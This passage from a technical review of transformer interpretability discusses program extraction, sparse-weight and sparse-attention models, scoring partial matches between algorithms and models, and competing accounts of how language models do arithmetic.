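There are also exceptions to the link between succeeding on long inputs and decompiling into a short program. Huang and colleagues repeated the eight successful algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds each. Of the 80 models, at least three failed on long inputs but could still be decompiled, and at least three succeeded on long inputs but could not be.

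A person still has to interpret many of the extracted programs, because the library could replace only 34% of the *select* operations and 19% of the MLPs, and the rest remain tables of numbers. In the sorting program, for example, the *select* matrix gives its highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Attention therefore favours the next number in the sorted list, and the MLP sharpens the result.

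The program for brackets nested up to four deep is easier to follow. It attends evenly to everything, as the counting program does, and allows another opening bracket only if

$$\#\text{open} - \#\text{close} < 4 \cdot \#\text{start}$$

Attention spread evenly over all positions gives each symbol's share of the text, not its count. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the other shares with the marker's share makes the rule independent of length.

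The method applies to small models built like GPT-2 and trained on one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple program. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, but they don't test this.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

A researcher may not need to extract a program from a large model if a smaller one runs the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two models run the same algorithm without having to describe it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

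Nobody can list every such model, so they take samples. They make a variant of model 1 by altering parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then compare model 1's internal states with those of its own variant and those of model 2, measuring how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other. If both models run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. They do the same starting from model 2, and repeat the whole procedure $n$ times. If a model's own variant is closer in $s$ of the $2n$ comparisons, the score is

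$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

A score of 1 means that the variants were closer half the time, and 0 means that they always were (or never).

They first applied the test to their 600 permutation-detecting models, whose programs they knew. Models with the same program scored high. Comparisons within the group of four sorting programs averaged 0.43, while those between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflects broad similarities between programs that differ in detail.

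They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about "Mary" and "John". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, which suggests that a researcher could study the smaller model instead of the larger one.

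This second test is less conclusive. Models in one family share training data and many other features besides the algorithm, and these alone could make their states similar. Sun and Toneva also made the variants by altering components outside the circuits that other researchers had found, so if those circuits were incomplete, some variants may not run the original algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

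Even a reliable score would not show what individual heads do, because it compares whole internal states. Two models could both score 1 even if one computes each step in a separate head and the other computes every step across several heads.

### Building the match into training

*Learning Transformer Programs*, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), changed the transformer architecture so that a trained model converts directly into a program. The model's variables and attention are discrete, and each head writes to its own part of the residual stream instead of adding to a shared total. No step can therefore exist only in the sum of several heads' outputs, and each head has a single readable job by design. On small tasks such as sorting, these models performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

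InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) keeps the standard architecture and trains the model to follow a chosen algorithm. Like distributed alignment search, it uses interchange interventions, but it adjusts the model's weights rather than a map, until each swap has the effect it would have in the algorithm. This training makes heads match their steps, and a further penalty stops other parts of the model from affecting the answer. Sun and Toneva used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to make their 600 models, and the high accuracy of those models suggests that the loss in performance can be small. But those models are small, and someone has to supply the algorithm.

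More recent work constrains the model without choosing an algorithm. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains models in which nearly all weights are zero. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) takes existing language models and removes most of the connections that attention makes between positions.

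| | Gao and colleagues | Draye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What remains | About 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models | 0.22% of attention connections in GPT-2, 0.44% in OLMo-7B |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of similar ability | Loss rises from 3.48 to about 3.50 (GPT-2) and from 2.25 to about 2.29 (OLMo-7B) |
| Largest model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 7 billion parameters |
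| Size of circuits | About 16 times fewer connections | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads |
| Evidence of single-purpose heads | Anecdotal | Cleaner patterns on a copying task |

#### Sparse weights

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. A model that spreads a variable over many dimensions would need many weights to read it, so this training favours storing each variable in few dimensions. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

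One model solves that task with two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detects an opening quotation mark and the second records whether it is single or double. The head uses the first as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. In RASP, this is one *select* and one *aggregate*.

Another model closes nested lists by counting brackets. One head attends evenly to the text and averages a signal for opening brackets, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Unlike the bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted, this circuit doesn't compare the average with the start marker's share. It should therefore fail on long lists, where the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model does. This is good evidence for the match, because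 the algorithm correctly predicted a mistake on new inputs.

These circuits show what some heads do on particular tasks, but not that the heads do nothing else. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of its components' 41 connections to the rest of the network. Only some components kept the same meaning on all the training text. In more complex tasks, the model often spread a concept over several components that also did other work, though it did this less than ordinary models do. Gao and colleagues gave each head only 16 dimensions because smaller heads seemed to them more likely to have a single purpose.

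The evidence is stronger for individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary model Pythia-70M.

A readable circuit can still misdescribe the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 critique, replicates the main results but argues that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues find a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. That shows the circuit can do the task alone, but the complete model may also use other routes. They found that removing the circuit severely harms performance, but accept that only a test like causal scrubbing could give full confidence.

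#### Sparse attention

Draye and colleagues add a gate to each attention weight. The head's output becomes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $G_{ij}$ is 1 with a probability that depends on the query and the key, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit.

A head with gates can attend to no positions when the program selects none, which an ordinary softmax head cannot do. In the sparse GPT-2 that Draye and colleagues trained on 64-token texts, a head has on average at most one open gate per seven positions.

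Draye and colleagues compared the models on copying by giving each a string of letters followed by most of the same string. It took 61 heads to explain 90% of the preference for the correct next letter in the original GPT-2, and nine in the sparse version. These nine had clean patterns, with each position attending a fixed distance back. The paper calls them induction heads, but on this prompt an induction head would look the same as a head that always attends the same distance back. Testing one task also can't show that a head has only one purpose.

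The method's great advantage is that it works on a model as large as 7 billion parameters, with little loss in performance. But the extra training changes the model's weights and may have moved the copying to different heads, so the sparse model's nine heads may not be the ones that matter most in the original.

### What a readable model is good for

All these training methods face the objection that studying a model trained to be readable reveals little about ordinary ones. The methods constrain training to prevent the tangled arrangements that make ordinary heads hard to match, so finding a clean head afterwards doesn't show that ordinary training produces clean heads. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, calls the need to train a special model a downside worth accepting because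 the circuits are so clean.

Gao and colleagues found that ordinary models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists. This is some evidence that those models also count brackets by averaging, although other algorithms could get worse with length too.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with a different variable had a weaker effect. These results, which they call preliminary, suggest that the two models share some variables, but not that the ordinary model computes them with similar heads.

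The better argument for readable models is that they provide known answers for testing methods. When a method finds no matching head in an ordinary language model, researchers can't tell whether the method failed or the head doesn't exist, but they can check in a model built to run a particular algorithm. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes this argument for MLPs, using a language model's sparse, readable neurons as a reference for comparing methods that look for features. InterpBench does the same for circuits, including attention heads. As with Tracr's compiled models, failing a test with a known answer is strong evidence against a method, even if readable models differ from ordinary ones in some ways.

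Passing such a test is weaker evidence, especially about whether heads share steps. If every step in the test models has its own head, a search for single heads will do well even if it can't handle shared steps. The test set therefore also needs models whose heads share steps in a known way.

The simplest such model replaces a readable head, whose OV circuit is $W$, with two heads that have the same attention pattern and the OV circuits $3W$ and $-2W$. The layer's output stays the same, but removing either head now has a large effect, and neither head alone has the right gain. A harder version could adapt the training behind InterpBench so that swapping the layer's summed output has the predicted effect, with a penalty that stops any single head from producing it. A good method should then find the variable in the sum and show that no single head carries it.

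## Judging and reporting a partial match

When a researcher tests an algorithm on an ordinary trained model, the score usually falls between failure and success. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what it means if 70% of swaps succeed. The proposed algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading.

A partial match can arise in at least three ways. The model may run the algorithm imperfectly, run it only on some inputs, or run a different computation that the algorithm merely summarizes.

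### What an average hides

Take an induction head with invented scores. On 82% of the positions where the induction rule applies, at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text, and the head's largest weight falls on the predicted position 99% of the time. On the other 18%, only the current token matches, and the head succeeds 60% of the time. Its average is

$$0.82 \times 0.99 + 0.18 \times 0.60 \approx 0.92$$

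A head that failed on a random 8% of positions would have the same average. In the invented case, though, 90% of the failures come from less than a fifth of the positions, so the length of the match affects the head in a way the rule omits. A researcher who checked 50 positions by eye would see about four failures, too few to notice what they have in common.

The average also depends on the text. If the current token were the only match at 60% of the positions, the same head would score 0.76.

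Swaps make the problem worse because each one involves two inputs. If an algorithm fits 82% of inputs, it fits both inputs in only 67% of random pairs ($0.82^2$).

### Failures that look random

"Noise" here means interference from features that the algorithm leaves out. It can't mean chance, because a transformer computes the same internal state every time it runs on the same text. To test for noise, a researcher can keep the algorithm's variables fixed and change everything else, such as the topic or the names. If the failures are noise, they should appear and disappear with these changes and be about equally common for all values of the variables. They should also be most common where the model scored the right answer only slightly above the alternatives.

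If no property of the inputs predicts the failures on new text, that is also evidence that the failures are noise, but only weak evidence, because the researcher may not have thought of the right property.

Pairs of inputs can also be used to test whether failures follow a pattern. If a swap between any two of 1,000 inputs had an independent 20% chance of failing, the largest group in which every pair succeeds would almost certainly have fewer than 40 inputs. A much larger group is evidence of a pattern.

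### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues let different algorithms explain different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and wrote a candidate algorithm for each possible state of the computation. In some candidates the model still holds a number separately, in others it has added two, and in the last it has added all three. They then used distributed alignment search to look for each candidate's variable in every layer.

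The separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the complete sum did. Between those layers, the candidates with separate numbers or partial sums all fitted partly. The complete sum fitted perfectly in every layer, but this is trivial because that candidate specifies no intermediate steps.

To combine the candidates, Pîslar and colleagues tested swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each candidate, they searched for the largest group of inputs on which it reached a chosen accuracy. They assigned the largest of these groups to its candidate, removed those inputs and repeated the search. Any inputs left over went to the trivial candidate. The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial candidates. This measure matters because assigning every input to the trivial candidate gives perfect accuracy.

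The second task was to evaluate short logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single candidates covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy was only 80%, single candidates covered every input, so combining them gained nothing.

Part of this gain is automatic, because adding candidates to choose from rarely reduces the number of inputs covered. Pîslar and colleagues also chose and scored the groups on the same 64 inputs, and there are no other inputs to test them on.

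A combination may also reflect a single algorithm that progresses at different speeds on different inputs, rather than several algorithms. For example, at layer 7, the addition model may already have added the first two numbers on some inputs but not on others.

### Grouping inputs by fit

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start with one algorithm and look for the inputs it fits:

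1. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. They find a place in the model that seems to hold the algorithm's variable.
3. They link two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted answers, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. They train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The last step provides the check on new inputs that the 64 logical expressions couldn't. Li and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

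| Task | Model | Fit over all inputs | Where the algorithm fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a logical formula | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | About 78% of swaps | Within two groups that differ in one part of the formula |
| Recall an item from ten similar statements | Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 24% of pairs | When the question is about one of the first three statements or the last |
| Identify a city's language | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% of swaps | Among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities |

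#### A missing variable

The logical formula was $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true half the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and found an early location where 78% of swaps worked. The groups showed that this was because $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always false in one group, so the answer there depended only on $o_3$, and always true in the other.

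A short calculation supports this explanation. If the location holds only $o_3$, a swap succeeds whenever $o_3$ is true in the source. Otherwise it succeeds only if base and source agree on $o_1 \wedge o_2$, which is true a quarter of the time. The expected score is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac34\right)^2\right] \approx 0.81$$

which is close to the measured 0.78. Here the partial fit came from a missing variable. Li and colleagues added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the algorithm and repeated the procedure, which then separated $o_1$ from $o_2$. This recovered the whole formula and ruled out $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which always gives the same answers.

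#### A rule that fails in the middle

In the second task, the model reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. It worked for statements near the ends of the list and failed for the fourth through ninth.

A classifier that used only the place in the list picked out a group of inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the success rate rose to 98%. This is good evidence because many swaps within the group are between different places and must change the answer.

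The wrong answers after a swap might show what happens with the middle statements, which the groups don't show. If the model gives the item next to the predicted one, its record of the position is probably imprecise. If it keeps its original answer, it probably has another way to find the item.

#### A group that can't test the rule

The third result needs more caution. About 98% of swaps succeeded when both cities were English-speaking, and likewise when both were Spanish-speaking. But swapping the language variable between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a swap that had no effect would also count as a success.

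Li and colleagues conclude that the location they found separates a few large language groups and doesn't represent language in general. Even this conclusion may be too strong, since the 98% result doesn't show that the location affects the model's answer. A researcher who groups inputs should therefore report how well a swap with no effect would score in each group.

### When the algorithm is only a summary

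An algorithm can also fit well even when no part of the model carries out its steps. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that this is the normal relation between symbolic rules and intuitive thought. He proposed that intuitive processing can be described exactly only at the level of many small numerical units, and that rules over familiar concepts approximate what those units do, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

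His example is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Other units each represent one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over many of these units.

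The network always answers correctly when given a well-posed question and unlimited time, as if it contained Ohm's law. When given contradictory information, it satisfies as many of its constraints as possible, even if this violates the law. With less time, its answers get worse gradually. Someone who tested it only under ideal conditions would find that it matched Ohm's law perfectly, even though the law isn't written anywhere in the network.

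This suggests two tests. If a rule is only an approximation, errors should grow gradually as conditions become less ideal, whereas a switch between algorithms should produce a sharper boundary. Removing a few units from the circuit network should also impair performance on some combinations of values but not others, whereas deleting a stored rule would impair it on all of them.

Smolensky set out a position about human cognition and explicitly left its defence to others. He and his colleagues also built the knowledge into the circuit network by hand, so the example shows that such a network is possible but not that training would produce one. His later work on compiled networks starts from the opposite possibility, that a transformer can run symbolic rules exactly. He and his colleagues write in that work that finding the same mechanisms in trained language models would vindicate symbolic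 theory.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for arithmetic in four language models, including Llama3-8B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. These heads and MLPs account for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of those MLPs, or 1.5%, are necessary.

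Many of these neurons follow a simple rule, or heuristic. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No such rule gives the answer alone, but if a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised those of numbers below 165, only 158 would get a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add up many such rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general algorithm or memorised sums.

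Their automatic method assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts, which is a fairly lenient threshold. The researchers also chose the types after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that this choice reflects human ideas of what a rule is.

The removal tests are stronger evidence. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts to which that type applies, and by less on other prompts. We would expect this uneven damage if no single procedure handles all the numbers.

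The analysis of wrong answers is less conclusive. Nikankin and colleagues expected the models to fail when too few rules applied. But in a sample of 100 prompts, the prompts the models got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, though the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

### Evidence for a real algorithm

The clearest case of a real arithmetic algorithm comes from small transformers trained to add numbers modulo $p$, where counting starts again after $p$, as on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a one-layer model does this. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so numbers that pass $p$ wrap around by themselves. It does this on five circles at once, each with a different frequency $k$. The score of a possible answer $c$ is, in simplified form,

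$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{p}\right)$$

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. A wrong answer may have a cosine near 1 on one circle but not on all five. The same formula covers every pair of numbers, so it is a general procedure rather than a collection of special cases.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized language models add with the same kind of algorithm, known as the Clock, even though they were trained on general text rather than a single task. These models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use the Clock because it is more accurate than adding along the line alone. Their evidence for this explanation is preliminary and comes from GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues also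 studied.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one point on a circle of period 10 might compute

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s - 8)}{10}\right)$$

for a sum $s$. This is 1 if the sum ends in 8 and 0.81 if it ends in 7 or 9. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron becomes a heuristic for "the answer ends in 8". A much slower circle with a high threshold would pick out a range, like the one from 150 to 180. Looking at neurons one at a time therefore can't separate a Clock from a bag of heuristics, and removing a few of a Clock's neurons could also cause patchy damage.

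The studies also differ in scope. Kantamneni and Tegmark's result is about addition, while Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. They accept that circular features play a part but think many other rules contribute too.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews the evidence on both sides. It cites Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and used them to explain why models often get a single digit wrong. Such mistakes can help decide between the accounts. A model that handles digits separately might answer 258 instead of 158, while a model that uses rules about ranges should be unlikely to make such a large error.

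A more direct test is to change the angle on one circle and check whether the answer shifts by the predicted amount for every pair of numbers. If it does, the model has a general procedure, however many neurons carry it out. If the answer shifts as predicted for only some pairs, "Clock" is at best a summary of many local rules.

### How much fit a purpose needs

#### Predicting behaviour

An approximate summary can be good enough for prediction, just as classical mechanics is good enough for designing bridges. The errors that matter are wrong predictions of the model's output on the inputs it will receive, weighted by how common and how serious they are. Separate scores for each group of inputs are therefore more useful than an average, because a reader can reweight them for a new mix of text.

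The main danger is using the algorithm outside the range where it holds. The best evidence that it holds on unfamiliar inputs is a successful prediction about them, such as Gao and colleagues' prediction that a model averaging brackets would fail on long lists.

#### Editing a model

Editing needs a closer match to the mechanism, because the researcher changes the model's internal state or weights. The algorithm must correctly identify where the model stores a variable and which components use it. An edit can fail if a backup head still supplies the old value, and it can cause damage if the edited component has other functions.

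RAVEL, the benchmark behind the experiment on cities, scores both kinds of error. A good edit to a city's language should change the language the model gives and leave its answers about the city's country, continent and time zone unchanged. An edit that works 92% of the time may be useful if someone checks every result, but a researcher who applies it widely needs to know which inputs it fails on. She also needs to test it on ordinary, unrelated text.

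#### Auditing for unwanted behaviour

Auditors look for behaviour that may be very rare, so a high average fit is of little use to them. If a model does something harmful on one input in 100,000, an algorithm that never predicts the harm can still be right 99.999% of the time. False alarms waste time, but predicting harmless behaviour where the model does harm is a more serious error.

Random testing can't easily rule this out. If $n$ random tests find no harmful behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about

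$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still misbehave on one input in 1,000. Someone who deliberately hid a trigger would also choose one that random tests are unlikely to include.

An auditor should therefore look first at the inputs that the algorithm doesn't explain. A partial match can help find these inputs, but it can't show that the model is safe on them.

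### What to report

A report on a partial match should let readers judge whether the fit is good enough for their purpose. The table lists six things to include and fills them in for an imagined claim about the induction head from the start of this section. All the numbers are invented.

| What to report | Imagined example |
|---|---|
| The claim made | The head attends where the induction rule predicts. The report doesn't claim that the head copies what it finds, that the model needs it, or that it has no other job. |
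| The inputs covered | 5,000 positions in news articles and code where the current token had occurred exactly once before. |
| The unit used | One whole head out of 144, chosen on separate texts. |
| The controls passed | The head's score beat the best score from the same search with mismatched patterns, and the rule beat both a fixed-distance rule and attention to the first token. |
| The unexplained share | The head misses the predicted position 8% of the time, mostly where only one token matches. In a separate sample of ordinary text, 65% of the positions where the head is strongly active have no earlier match. |
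| The rival algorithms tried | A rule that requires two matching tokens scores 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the original. The researcher didn't test rules that match by sound or meaning. |

The unexplained share needs both figures because the 8% counts only positions where the rule applies.

The rival scored lower because requiring two matching tokens is too strict, as the head often follows a match of one. But treating all matches alike is also wrong. The researcher could next divide the positions where only one token matches, for instance by whether that token is common or rare, and check on new text whether this division predicts the failures.

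A summary of a partial match is more useful when it states where the match holds and how much remains unexplained. For example: "On news and code, this head attends to the predicted token in 99% of cases where at least two tokens match and in 60% where only one does. Most of its activity on ordinary text remains unexplained." The summary "We found an induction head with 92% accuracy" leaves out most of this information. From the fuller version, a reader could predict the head's attention on similar text where at least two tokens match. She would also know that the report doesn't justify removing the head to stop the model from copying, or ruling out unwanted behaviour.
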